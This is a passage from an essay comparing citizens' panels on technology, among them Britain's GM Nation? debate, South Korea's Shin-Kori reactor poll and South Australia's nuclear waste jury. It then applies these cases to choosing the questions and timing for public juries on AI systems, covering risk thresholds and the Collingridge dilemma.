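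The main debate ran for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003, and anybody could take part. Six national meetings with professional facilitators drew about 1,000 people. Local authorities and other large organisations hosted about 40 more meetings, and voluntary groups held an estimated 600, many of them without the organisers' knowledge. At one point, a group campaigning on GM had the most up-to-date list of local events on its website. In all, perhaps 20,000 people went to a meeting. The organisers supplied booklets and a video of conversations between farmers, scientists and consumers, but according to the Open University, most people found these materials uninspiring and ignored them.

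People could also fill in a 13-question questionnaire about their attitudes, on paper or online, and the organisers received 36,553 responses. According to GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a press report on a campaign site, 54% of respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and another 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination. Only 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances, and 86% were not happy to eat GM food.

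The organisers knew that open meetings attract people with strong views, so as a control they recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population. They excluded anyone already involved in the controversy and divided the recruits into ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members filled in the same questionnaire both times. Between meetings, they researched the subject on their own, using the official materials and anything else they could find, and kept diaries of what they read, thought and discussed. These groups were the smallest part of GM Nation? and the closest to a mini-public.

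According to the official summary, reproduced in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, most of the active participants denied that GM had any benefit except to the companies promoting it. The recruited members were less definite. They worried about health and the environment but were more willing to accept that GM might have benefits. Their main feeling was uncertainty, and they readily admitted that they knew little about GM.

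The official report also found that people's attitudes hardened as they became more engaged, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*. The recruited groups offer some support for this, because they were the only participants the organisers questioned both before and after a period of learning. But there were only 77 of them, and they did their reading during a noisy public campaign. Comparing them with the people at the open meetings is even weaker evidence, since those people may have become engaged because they were already hostile.

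The evaluators commissioned a survey of the wider public to check the debate's results. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that interviewers questioned 1,363 people at home between July and September 2003, and that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that the evaluators concluded in February 2004 that the debate had been an innovative and important experiment but had overstated the strength of feeling against GM.

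The same survey still found widespread unease. In it, 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, and 79% wanted organisations separate from the government to regulate GM food. Most people were worried about GM, but far fewer had made up their minds against it. The questionnaires could not show this difference because so many of the people who filled them in had already decided against GM.

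### The government's decision

On 9 March 2004, Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, told Parliament that the government would oppose the commercial growing of GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU under the methods tested in British trials (Hansard, 2004). It agreed in principle to the growing of one type of GM maize until October 2006, on two conditions. Farmers had to grow it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment. The companies had to monitor changes in weedkiller use and submit new evidence if they wanted to renew the licence.

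The government took this division between crops from the field trials. *GM Crops in the UK* (2004), a briefing by the UK Parliament's science office, summarises the results. Fields of GM beet and spring rape had fewer weeds, insects and seeds for birds than conventional fields. GM maize fields had more weeds, and at certain times of year more butterflies and bees. The main findings of the public debate, by contrast, were general unease, mistrust of government and multinational companies, and little support for early commercial growing. These findings gave no reason to treat maize differently from beet.

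John Whittingdale, speaking for the opposition, asked what the point of the debate had been if ministers ignored it. He said it had shown that 90% of the public opposed commercial growing. Within six months, a politician was therefore presenting the answers of self-selected respondents as the opinion of the country. He also cited leaked minutes in which a cabinet sub-committee, having settled the matter nearly a month earlier, noted that the public was unlikely to be receptive. Beckett replied that the Commission had always intended the debate as a way to explore the range of people's concerns and questions, not as a referendum.

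She was right about what the Commission had proposed, and a government that let volunteers at open meetings decide its farming policy would have been hard to defend. But her reply also shows how little the original pledge committed the government to. Ministers can say they have taken almost any view into account, and nobody had specified beforehand what they would have to do differently if the public opposed the crops.

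The debate may have had some effect on the rules around the decision. Beckett proposed a code of practice with legal backing for farmers who grew GM crops, guidance on voluntary GM-free zones, and consultation on compensation for other farmers, which the GM industry would have to fund. She said that this met the public's wish for caution, strong regulation and clear labelling. However, the Commission had asked for enforceable rules and compensation in its report the previous November, and the labelling requirements came from the EU. Because the public's wishes agreed with the experts' advice, nobody can separate their effects. Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence to be minor and could find no clear contribution to the policy.

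Three weeks later, on 31 March, Bayer CropScience, the only company with permission to grow the maize, dropped its plans because government constraints had made the crop uneconomic, as Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports. Opponents of GM got the result they had asked for, but this is poor evidence that the debate worked, because the economic study had already warned that hostile public attitudes and supermarket policies would limit any profit from existing GM crops. Consumers already had some power over the technology before the debate, through what they were willing to buy.

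### How the evaluators judged GM Nation?

The evaluators judged the exercise by nine criteria that Gene Rowe, a member of the team, had drawn up with Lynn Frewer in 2000 from a review of the literature. The criteria have since become a common starting point for judging public participation. In the table, the entries for early involvement and transparency are facts from the evaluators' account of the debate, and the rest are what they found or decided.

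| Criterion | What it requires | GM Nation? |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Participants resemble the affected public | Not particularly representative, and more negative about GM food than the public |
| Independence | Organisers run the process without bias | Participants generally rated the organisers highly |
| Early involvement | The public comes in as soon as value judgements matter | Lay workshops came before the main debate but four years after the government started the field trials |
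| Influence | The results have a genuine effect on policy | Minor |
| Transparency | The public can see what is going on and how decisions come about | The steering board held open meetings |
| Access to resources | Participants have what they need for the task | Insufficient, especially time |
| Task definition | The nature and scope of the task are clear | Unclear aims, a major criticism |
| Structured decision-making | The procedure organises and displays how participants decide | Changed to "structured dialogue", because participants had no decision to make |
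| Cost-effectiveness | The exercise is worth its cost | Left out as unclear and too hard to establish |

The evaluators collected several kinds of evidence on the same points. An observer with a checklist attended each national meeting, most of the early workshops and a few other events. Participants completed a short questionnaire at the event and took a longer one home. The team also interviewed members of the steering board, tracked press and broadcast coverage, and used the public survey to test representativeness. When observers and participants reached similar conclusions, the evaluators had more confidence in both.

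They also asked participants open questions about what had been good and bad about the events. Many answers matched the nine criteria. Participants complained, for example, that most people at the national meetings opposed GM, so they could not have a proper debate with anyone on the other side. But many also judged the event by whether they had learned anything, which is not one of the criteria.

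The steering board's own measures of success were much less useful. The board wrote them down only after the evaluators prompted it, and the evaluators received the final list after the first workshop. Some of the objectives, such as holding an "innovative" debate, were impossible to measure. The board had no money for an evaluation and got one because a group of academics offered to work unpaid. Contractors were uneasy about the sudden scrutiny. They kept observers out of the workshop for people active on GM, and the evaluators could watch only two of the ten narrow-but-deep groups. A commissioning body can avoid most of these problems by appointing evaluators before contractors and agreeing in writing what the evaluators may see.

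The government also gave the debate little time. A committee of MPs concluded that the debate was worthwhile but a missed opportunity, and that limits on its timing, length and budget had made it harder to reach people without settled views. The steering board had to report within ten weeks of the last meeting. The evaluators said the resulting analysis was rushed and under-resourced, and that its methods were worrying.

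Rowe and Frewer's list is a good guide to running a panel, but it does not weight the criteria. A panel could meet every criterion except influence. That might be tolerable for a body that only wants to know what people think, but a panel meant as a check on experts would have failed, however fair and well organised its meetings were. Influence also takes the longest to judge. The evaluators published their main report in February 2004, a month before the government announced its decision.

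### Panels without a decision to inform

Unlike GM Nation?, the American panel that Guston studied had no government waiting for its result. A non-profit group with no role in making policy organised the panel, a consensus conference on telecommunications and the future of democracy held by fifteen people from the Boston area in April 1997. Guston found that it had no substantive effect on policy, and the experts and officials he studied rarely changed their minds about telecommunications. Decision-makers had hardly been involved, and the conference produced only five news items.

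Several later panels on new technologies were in a similar position. NanoJury UK met in Halifax, in northern England, in summer 2005 to consider nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on a scale of billionths of a metre. Greenpeace, the *Guardian* newspaper and research centres at the universities of Cambridge and Newcastle backed it. The jurors first spent some weeks on a local issue they chose, which gave them practice at questioning witnesses. Their recommendations on nanotechnology included safety testing and plain labelling for products that contain manufactured nanoparticles. Ministers had not asked for these recommendations and had no particular decision to apply them to.

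In the United States, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, which Hendriks quotes, directed the national research programme to gather public views through means such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences. The concerns it listed included the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". In March 2008, university researchers held the National Citizens' Technology Forum on the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. Its 74 participants, at six sites, met in person at the beginning and the end and online in between. By the end, they were less confident that the benefits would exceed the risks. The forum showed that people in distant states could deliberate together at moderate cost, but no agency was about to make a decision on human enhancement.

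The Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, held in Canberra in 2021, was also a research project. About two dozen people spent four days considering the conditions, if any, under which editing human embryos might be acceptable. Australian law already prohibited changes that a child would inherit. When a jury meets before politicians take up an issue, positions have not hardened and lobbyists have less reason to interfere, but its report may be several years old by the time anybody needs it.

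### Effects on thinking and on the members

Where panels fail to change policy, their supporters often point to effects on public debate, but these vary widely. Danish conferences often produced more than a hundred press clippings, according to figures Hendriks collected. A British conference on plant biotechnology in 1994 led to 152 news items, and an Australian one on GM food in 1999 led to 287. A German conference on genetic testing in 2001 led to only 37. Journalists in several countries were more interested in the novelty of ordinary people questioning scientists than in their conclusions.

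The German panel nevertheless revealed a division between the sexes that had not come up in any of the expert committees or in the wider public discussion. All eleven women on the panel opposed the genetic testing of embryos before implantation, and all but one of the men supported it. One panel is far too small to show that German women and men in general disagreed, but the result was a good reason to conduct a proper survey. A panel that had to produce a single agreed text might have hidden the disagreement.

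Politicians and experts who come into contact with panels tend to revise their opinion of lay people, but seldom of the technology. Someone who learns that a furniture maker and a stockbroker can follow an argument about gene transfer may be more willing to commission a panel next time. That helps the method, but not the first panel's recommendations.

The effects on panel members are the best documented. Evaluations in several countries found that members took the task seriously and learned a good deal, including how uncertain expert knowledge can be, and that many changed their preferences. Some went on to join associations or sit on official committees. After the Bavarian planning cells on consumer protection, 99.5% of participants said they would recommend the experience to others. Most of this evidence comes from asking people who had volunteered and stayed to the end, so it is probably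 biased in the panels' favour. It still counts against the objection that ordinary people cannot cope with technical subjects. But civic education for a few dozen people would not justify the price of a consensus conference, and the members did not attend for that reason. Guston's panellists supported holding more such panels "if the government listened to the panel and acted on what we did".

### NASA's asteroid mission and the conditions for influence

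The strongest American case of influence concerns a NASA asteroid mission rather than genes or nanotechnology. In 2013 NASA asked for ideas for planning a mission to capture an asteroid, or part of one, and the ECAST network proposed asking the public. Kaplan and colleagues report that 186 people attended one-day forums at two sites in 2014, and that there was also an online version. NASA was considering two capture methods, and the participants almost unanimously preferred the one that would also develop technology for voyages to Mars and for planetary defence (protecting the Earth from asteroids).

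NASA chose that option. It had many technical reasons to do so, but it also considered the results of the forums. In 2018 a NASA official said publicly that the participants' emphasis on planetary defence had influenced the later creation of an office for it. If so, lay people helped make planetary defence a higher priority at the agency, which is a greater influence than agreeing with a choice the engineers might have made anyway. NASA cancelled the capture mission in 2017, before it flew.

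Kaplan and colleagues are members of ECAST and so have an interest in presenting the forums as a success, but they are frank about the main weakness. NASA helped to design the forums, and its priorities determined which questions the participants discussed. The participants could choose between two ways of catching an asteroid, both acceptable to the agency. ECAST began to include the option of not going ahead only in later projects. It is much easier for participants to influence a decision on such terms than it was in Britain, where most of the people who turned up wanted the government to say no.

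ECAST's other projects suggest that close contact with decision-makers led them to use the results. A series of forums on how communities could prepare for extreme weather did not include passing the results on to local planners, and many of the planners did not use them. In Buffalo, New York, the regional transport council itself hosted a forum on driverless vehicles and used the local results in its strategic planning.

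Working closely with decision-makers can also cause problems, as a project on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet showed. Harvard scientists planning a field experiment asked ECAST to hold a forum about it. The organisers were wary of being used to win acceptance for a contested project, so they held broader forums instead, included opponents' views, and let participants reject such research altogether. Kaplan and colleagues believe that this made the results more legitimate. But the forums then had no particular decision to influence, and Kaplan and colleagues could trace no comparable effect.

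Timing also affected how much influence the panels had. Hendriks found that conferences in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany drew little response because they came after the decisions or after the press had lost interest. The Australian and Canadian conferences on GM food did somewhat better because they supported reforms that officials were already preparing. In 1987 the Danish parliament was likewise inclined to be cautious before the panel reported.

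In most cases where a panel had some effect, the choice was still open, and the people it advised were in regular contact with the organisers and did not strongly object to its answer. None of these cases shows a panel stopping something that a government or agency was determined to do. GM Nation? came closest to testing whether one could, but its participants were self-selected, so ministers could reasonably discount their views. A randomly chosen panel with the same message would have been harder to dismiss, but the 77 people who might have served as one were less sure of the answer than the self-selected participants.

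## When a public panel faced a yes-or-no decision: nuclear power and nuclear waste

In 2016, South Australia's government asked a large panel of ordinary people whether to store other countries' nuclear waste, and in 2017 South Korea's asked another whether to finish two partly built reactors. Both panels disagreed with their head of government, and in both cases the panel's verdict prevailed, though for different reasons.

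### South Korea's promise

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and scrap reactors 5 and 6 at Shin-Kori, on the south-eastern coast. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the two reactors were 28.8% complete, the state-run operator had already spent about $1.4 billion, and cancellation would bring the total loss to an estimated $2.3 billion. Measured by actual construction, only 10.4% of the work was done, so campaigners could describe the reactors as either a tenth or nearly a third built.

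Moon handed the decision to the public and, according to Huang, Chen and Park (2021) in *Democratic innovations as a party tool*, said he would accept the result unconditionally. On 27 June, the cabinet decided to halt construction during three months of public debate, Lim (2017) reports in *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors*. The operator expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News in *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. The nuclear regulator had approved construction a year earlier, so the panel did not have to decide whether the design met the safety rules.

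A nine-member committee ran the process. Academic institutions nominated 17 candidates, and the camps for and against the reactors could each list people they wanted to exclude. The committee chose a deliberative poll. Newspapers often called the participants a jury, however, and the final survey did function as a vote.

Interviewers first telephoned about 20,000 people. Participedia reports that 5,981 of them were interested in taking part, and that the committee drew 500 of these at random, balancing them by sex, age and opinion of the reactors. Balancing by opinion guards against the problem that spoiled GM Nation?, where people with strong views turned up in disproportionate numbers. Of those selected, 471 stayed until the vote.

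| Date in 2017 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Cabinet decides to halt construction |
| 24 July | Three-month deliberation process begins |
| 16 September | 478 members attend an orientation day |
| 21 September to 7 October | Committee releases 11 online lectures |
| 28 September | Committee posts a 70-page briefing book to members |
| 13 to 15 October | Members meet for three days and vote |
| 20 October | Committee announces the result |
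| 24 October | Government formally accepts it |

### Briefing by both sides

The committee wrote the first two chapters of the briefing book, one on the procedure and one on the science and history of nuclear power. Each camp then wrote a chapter, and the committee swapped the order of these two chapters in half the copies. Experts checked the figures but not the other arguments. The online lectures included one on the procedure and, for each of five themes, one from each camp.

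At the three-day meeting, members heard both camps on four topics. After each pair of presentations, they talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and each group chose one question for each camp. Speakers had two minutes to answer, two minutes to rebut the other camp's answer and one minute to respond to a rebuttal.

The camps fought hard over the evidence. They had agreed that if they could not settle a disputed claim, the other side's objection would appear in a footnote of the book. After publication, the Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which supported construction, complained that its camp had objected to 19 items in the opponents' chapter. It said two objections had led to changes and five appeared as footnotes, but the other twelve items were presented as fact. The delegation for resuming construction (2017) also protested that the committee had asked ministries to stop state research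 institutes and the operator from campaigning while the government was still promoting its phase-out.

The opponents complained too. The day before the orientation, they threatened to withdraw, saying the process was no longer fair or neutral. This account comes from the Korean Nuclear Society, which dismissed the complaint as far-fetched.

Neither camp left, and Moon's promise was probably the main reason. A camp that walked out would have left its opponents alone with the people making the decision.

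### How opinion moved

Support for finishing the reactors grew as the process went on. The committee's chairman, Kim Ji-hyung, said that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views (Jung 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). Much of the late shift came from undecided members. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, count about 130 of them just before the three-day meeting and about 13 after it.

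The final result was 59.5% for resuming construction and 40.5% for cancelling it. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) gives a raw count of 275 to 196, a slightly narrower margin, so the committee presumably weighted the answers to match the population. The count includes no undecided participants, which suggests that the deciding question allowed only two answers.

On a separate question, 53.2% of members wanted the country to use less nuclear power, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted more. There is no contradiction in wanting to finish two reactors and build no others. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, concludes that the undecided members were looking for a practical solution. The panel cared most about safety and wanted less nuclear power, but apparently thought renewable energy could not replace it immediately.

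The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, by a journalist who wanted the reactors cancelled, offers a less flattering explanation. He thinks members fell for the sunk cost fallacy, continuing a project because of money they could not get back. He also cites a professor's criticism that asking about the reactors and the phase-out in the same questionnaire encouraged people to avoid the extremes. Both points may have some merit, but finishing a partly built reactor costs less than building one from scratch, so members were not necessarily wrong to consider the completed work.

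Kim and Yim found signs that the last presentation members heard affected their answers. In response to an open question in the final survey about what the government should do next, many members called for compensation or safety measures for people living near the plants. The briefing had covered this in only one sentence of an online lecture, but the cancelling side raised it in a presentation just before the survey. Members may have thought of the neighbours on their own. Even if the presentation did sway them, the cancelling side still lost the vote.

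It is hard to say how much of the change in opinion came from the meeting, because television was broadcasting debates on the reactors to the whole country. Fishkin, in *Why deliberative polling?*, had advised the organisers to interview a control group from the original 20,000 at the time of the meeting, but the committee's four surveys do not appear to have included one. However, deliberative polling does not seem to inherently favour nuclear power. Matsui (2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in a Japanese deliberative poll in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident.

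### What Moon did with the result

Moon accepted the verdict within two days and asked supporters of his election pledge to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. On 24 October the government announced that construction would resume. It also published a plan to cut the number of reactors in the country to 14 by 2038, in line with the panel's other answer. Many environmental groups said they respected the decision. The main opposition party, which had wanted the reactors built, demanded an apology for the cost of the delay.

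The two reactors were still under construction in 2023, after a change of government, but the phase-out had ended. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea's 'unstable' nuclear energy policy* (2023) explains that Moon's party had never put the phase-out into law, so his successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, could easily reverse it in 2022. Public opinion also changed. In January 2026, Financial News' *Over 60% of the public supports nuclear power plants* (2026) reported two polls for the climate and energy ministry in which more than six in ten people supported building new reactors. It would be odd to hold a government to what 471 people had preferred nine years earlier, but a body that commissions a panel should know that the panel's advice on general policy may be dropped when the government changes.

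### Whose question was it?

Huang and colleagues argue that the ruling party used the panel as a political tool. The government chose the question and limited it to two reactors, leaving out whether the country should use nuclear power at all. It set the three-month period to suit a ministry's timetable for its next electricity plan. Either answer was acceptable to Moon, since a vote to cancel would have fulfilled his pledge and a vote to build allowed him to drop it without taking the blame. The five Korean interviews they cite were all with members of environmental organisations, whose side lost, but this doesn't undermine their point about how the government limited the question.

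Anti-nuclear groups had also asked for extra places for young people and residents near nuclear plants, but the government refused. About 3.8 million people live within 30 km of the Kori and Shin-Kori reactors, according to Korea Exposé's *Under Moon*. A nationally proportional sample would give them roughly 35 of the 471 places. That is fair for judging what the country wants but much less fair for deciding who should live beside the reactors.

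Members were mostly satisfied, but many complained that they had too little time to talk. An hour was short for ten people, and they spent a good part of it drafting their group's question. The Dissolve reports that organisers turned down a proposal for two separate discussion meetings because of the ten-day autumn holiday. Some commentators objected that halting construction beforehand pressured members to vote for cancellation, but the result suggests that this had little effect.

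The committee tried to address doubts about its fairness by publishing the minutes of its meetings and having an institute at Seoul National University oversee its work. This was a reasonable response to suspicions that the committee was rigging the procedure, but it didn't address the concerns of critics who thought the government had asked the wrong question.

### South Australia's two juries

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia set up a facility to store and dispose of other countries' nuclear waste. The plan involved 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, according to The Ecologist's *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump*. Green Career's *Jury votes down nuclear dump* reports that the commission predicted a storage facility could bring in $100 billion over its 120-year life.

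World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* describes how the state government consulted the public in stages. A first jury of 50 people chose the parts of the commission's report that everyone in the state needed to discuss. Officials then held more than 200 information sessions. Finally, the government asked a second jury of about 350, much larger than a normal citizens' jury, under what circumstances, if any, the state could take in foreign nuclear waste for storage and disposal. Unlike the Koreans, these jurors could say yes and attach conditions.

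The second jury met for six days over three weekends in October and November 2016. According to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*, the jury heard more than 100 witnesses, including economists, safety specialists and Aboriginal representatives. Two-thirds of the jurors decided that the state should not take the waste under any circumstances.

The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) lists the concerns in the jury's 50-page report as the economics of the plan, trust, safety and a lack of consent, particularly among Aboriginal people. The economic case depended on forecasts of what foreign customers would pay over more than a century, which jurors could doubt without being economists. Better forecasts might have persuaded some of the doubters, but they could not have resolved the objection that the people with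 a special claim to the land had not consented.

Jay Weatherill, the state premier, did not treat the verdict as final. He first said that the government had to consider all community views, and on 14 November he announced a referendum, according to Echo Education's *Should South Australia become the site of an international nuclear waste storage* (2016). But the opposition leader had declared the plan dead, and the head of the business lobby Business SA had said that "between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead". A Green member of the upper house pointed out that the government lacked the votes there to hold a referendum, according to Linksunten's *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?*, a campaigners' article. In 2017 Weatherill said his party would not take the plan any further in government.

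Both sides had criticised the jury. World Nuclear News, which covers the industry, remarked that the "randomly" selected jurors were weighted towards people who had opted in. The Ecologist, which opposed the plan, saw the jury as part of an attempt to manufacture support, though the jury rejected the plan. The complaint about volunteers applies to nearly every panel, since nobody can be forced to attend. The Korean method of balancing volunteers by their existing views is a good response.

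### Why these verdicts prevailed

In *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, Shin and Lee (2021) compared two South Korean deliberations on nuclear policy and concluded that deliberations work better when participants expect the government to accept the outcome. After a first public deliberation on spent nuclear fuel, from 2013 to 2015, the government drew up a plan that collapsed because environmental groups and residents near the plants opposed it. Civic groups from Ulsan later boycotted the entire deliberation on a fuel store at nearby Wolseong, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee*. Residents feared that temporary stores would become permanent, a concern the panel on the two reactors did not have to settle.

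The government also could not put off acting on the panel's report, because the halt to construction was costing about a billion won a day. South Australia had made no promise and had no construction to suspend. The jury's refusal there was easy to carry out, since the government only had to stop pursuing the project. Building a working waste facility after a yes would have been much harder.

Both panels also had powerful allies, so neither had to prevail against a united political establishment. The Korean verdict suited the state-run operator, its labour union, the nuclear industry and the main opposition party. In South Australia, the opposition could block the referendum and could use the jury's report to justify doing so. Still, each panel overcame the stated position of a president or premier, which none of the panels on gene technology clearly did.

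The Korean case is the better example for a body commissioning a panel on AI, but the comparison has limits. A reactor stands on one site, and the government that halted Shin-Kori also controlled the company building it. A frontier AI model usually belongs to a private company that can offer it in many countries at once, and if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, no government can recall it. Reactor designs are also well known by the time construction starts, and a regulator had already approved the Shin-Kori project. Evaluators may still be discovering what a new AI model can do while the panel is meeting.

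The difference in time is just as large. The Korean reactors were due to run until 2082, so a three-month pause was short compared with their working life. A leading AI model may have a successor within three months. The closest match in AI is a public agency deciding whether to adopt a particular system, because the agency can delay the contract, promise in advance to follow the panel's answer, and keep that promise without anyone else's permission.

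## Choosing the question to put to a jury, and the moment to ask it

When a public agency wants a jury's advice on an AI system, its choice of what to ask and when to ask it limits the answer before the jurors have met. The South Korean panel could only choose between finishing two reactors and cancelling them. South Australia's jury could have named conditions for taking the nuclear waste, so the government learned more from its refusal than it would have from a no to a yes-or-no question.

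### Questions a jury can answer

Carson (2018), in *Framing the Remit*, gives some tests for whether an issue suits a panel. She is research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which has run many Australian panels, including the one on nuclear waste. She says an issue is suitable if many people care about it, if there is a choice to make but no clearly right answer, and if officials need the public's judgement as well as the experts'. It is unsuitable if it is purely technical, needs an immediate response, needs only a yes or a no, or has a solution that officials have already settled on. DemocracyNext's *Choosing and wording the question* (2023) repeats these tests almost word for word.

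South Korea's panel answered a yes-or-no question, which Carson advises against, yet it gave the government an answer it could use. Carson also advises organisers to match the question closely to the decision that officials will make. When that decision is a yes or a no, her two pieces of advice conflict. For a panel meant as a check on experts, matching the decision is probably more important, because officials can easily ignore the answer to a question they did not have to settle.

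A commissioning body might give a panel any of several jobs in AI governance. One is to say what a society values and how much risk it will accept in return. This suits a panel well because it requires judgement more than specialist knowledge and can be done over months. France's climate assembly had a job of this kind. According to *Setting the Remit for a Climate Assembly* (Brancaforte and Pfeffer, 2022), its members had to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice", so they had to consider who should bear the burden.

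A panel is unsuited to diagnosing technical failures. If a hospital's AI system starts recommending the wrong doses, engineers have to find the cause within hours, from records that few people can read. Explaining some failures in detail to thirty lay people could also help someone cause the same failure elsewhere.

In an emergency there is no time to ask a panel, but officials who act alone may go further than the public would accept. A panel can help by setting limits in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. It could decide, for example, whether a regulator may shut a system down before hearing from its operator, for how long, and whom the regulator must tell.

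A panel can also review afterwards whether the officials and companies involved acted legitimately. Engineers would explain what happened, and the jurors would judge people's conduct, much as a court jury does after hearing forensic evidence.

### Value judgements inside risk estimates

In practice, experts can't estimate a risk without making value judgements, although this division of work assumes they can do so and then leave a jury to decide whether the risk is acceptable. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats risk as the uncertainty and severity of consequences for something that people value, so experts have to decide what counts as a loss before they can estimate the risk.

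Suppose a city is considering software that flags benefit claims for investigation. Of 100,000 claims, 1,000 are fraudulent. The software flags 900 of these, but it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claims. An engineer could truthfully tell a jury either that the software classifies about 95% of claims correctly or that about 85% of the claims it flags are honest. Judging the software by the first figure means counting a missed fraud and a wrongly flagged honest claim as equally bad, and jurors might reject that value judgement.

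The choice of comparison also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers measure "marginal risk", the extra risk compared with a baseline, which may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. This can hide a gradual rise in risk. If each release were 5% riskier than the last, ten releases would raise the risk by 63%, but no assessment would show an increase of more than 5%.

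In older industries, public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of the US aviation regulator, which requires that failures likely to bring down an aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The paper argues that regulators should set such limits for AI too, through democratically legitimate processes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that industry should not set them alone, partly because damage that a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

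AI companies currently decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that none documented a process for making this decision. Hardly any mentioned seeking outside guidance or public input. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept. Being able to build or test a model does not qualify anyone to choose between these thresholds.

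A jury could discuss where to draw such a line, but that would not be enough. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that risks from these models are extremely hard to estimate and that a fixed limit may encourage artificially low estimates. If a jury sets the limit and the company estimates the risk, the company might meet the limit by lowering its estimate, without making the model any safer.

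The division between jurors and experts is still useful, as long as jurors can question the estimates. They can do this without redoing the calculations, but they need to know which harms the experts counted, what the experts compared the system with, how uncertain they are, and whether anyone who made the estimates gains from a low figure.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a timing problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it fairly easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that by the time these effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

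A technology becomes harder to control once other people and systems have adapted to it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. A benefits office that has used screening software for five years may have lost the staff who used to check claims and may have planned its budget around the savings. Knowing that the software causes harm is then not enough to stop the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that control also requires legal authority, administrative capacity and political support.

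Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct. He recommended keeping several options open and, when nobody knows what correcting a mistake would cost, choosing options with low fixed costs. Ideally, people would also discover mistakes quickly. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* objects that this may mean acting too late to prevent harm. The objection is strong for an AI model that anyone can download, since nobody can take it back, but much weaker for a city that signs a one-year contract and keeps its old procedure running. Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for not explaining how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them influence.

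A jury could partly fill that gap if organisers choose the question with the dilemma in mind. Early on, jurors can say how much they would pay to be able to reverse the decision later, for instance by keeping trained staff or accepting a more expensive short contract. They can answer this without predicting what a system will do in five years, which experts often can't do either.

| Moment | What people know | What they can still change | What a jury could be asked |
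|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | The system's purpose, but little about its effects | Almost everything, including whether to build it | What problem needs solving, and would an AI system be an acceptable way to solve it? |
| Before release | Test results, some of them secret | Safeguards, access and the release date | Which risks are acceptable, and in return for which benefits? |
| Purchase by a public body | Test results, the price and perhaps other users' experience | Whether to buy, and the terms of the contract | Under what conditions, if any, should the body use it? |
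| After an incident | Actual harm and who suffered it | Rules, compensation and future use, often at high cost | Did the institutions act properly, and what must change before anyone uses the system again? |

The best time for a jury is usually when a public body is deciding whether to buy an AI system. The system already exists, so jurors can ask how it works, and the body can still decide not to buy it. The British charity RSA (2019) reported taking its work on public deliberation about AI into talks about buying AI for health and care with NHSX, which was then the English health service's digital unit.

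Before a release, there is usually too little time for a jury to consider a particular model, so the jury would have to agree on conditions beforehand. After an incident, a jury has the most evidence but can do the least for people who have already been harmed. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting fraud in child benefit claims used criteria that amounted to racial profiling, and officials wrongly accused many families. A jury convened afterwards could judge the officials' conduct and demand new rules, but it couldn't undo the years of harm to those families.

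A broad question can also come too late. Democracy Technologies reports that 60 Belgians chosen by lot met in early 2024, weeks before the European Parliament's last debate on the AI Act, to help shape a European vision for AI. The organisers did not ask them about a particular law. Their ideas might still be useful for later policy, but they had little chance of changing the Act.

One meeting may not be enough, even if it is well timed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing frameworks call for organisations to set objectives early and keep revising them. When AI systems change often, it is hard to tell when anyone knows enough to set those objectives. An update may also change how software behaves after a jury has approved it. The agency could ask jurors to specify which changes should bring the question back to a panel.

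### The Brussels electricity jury

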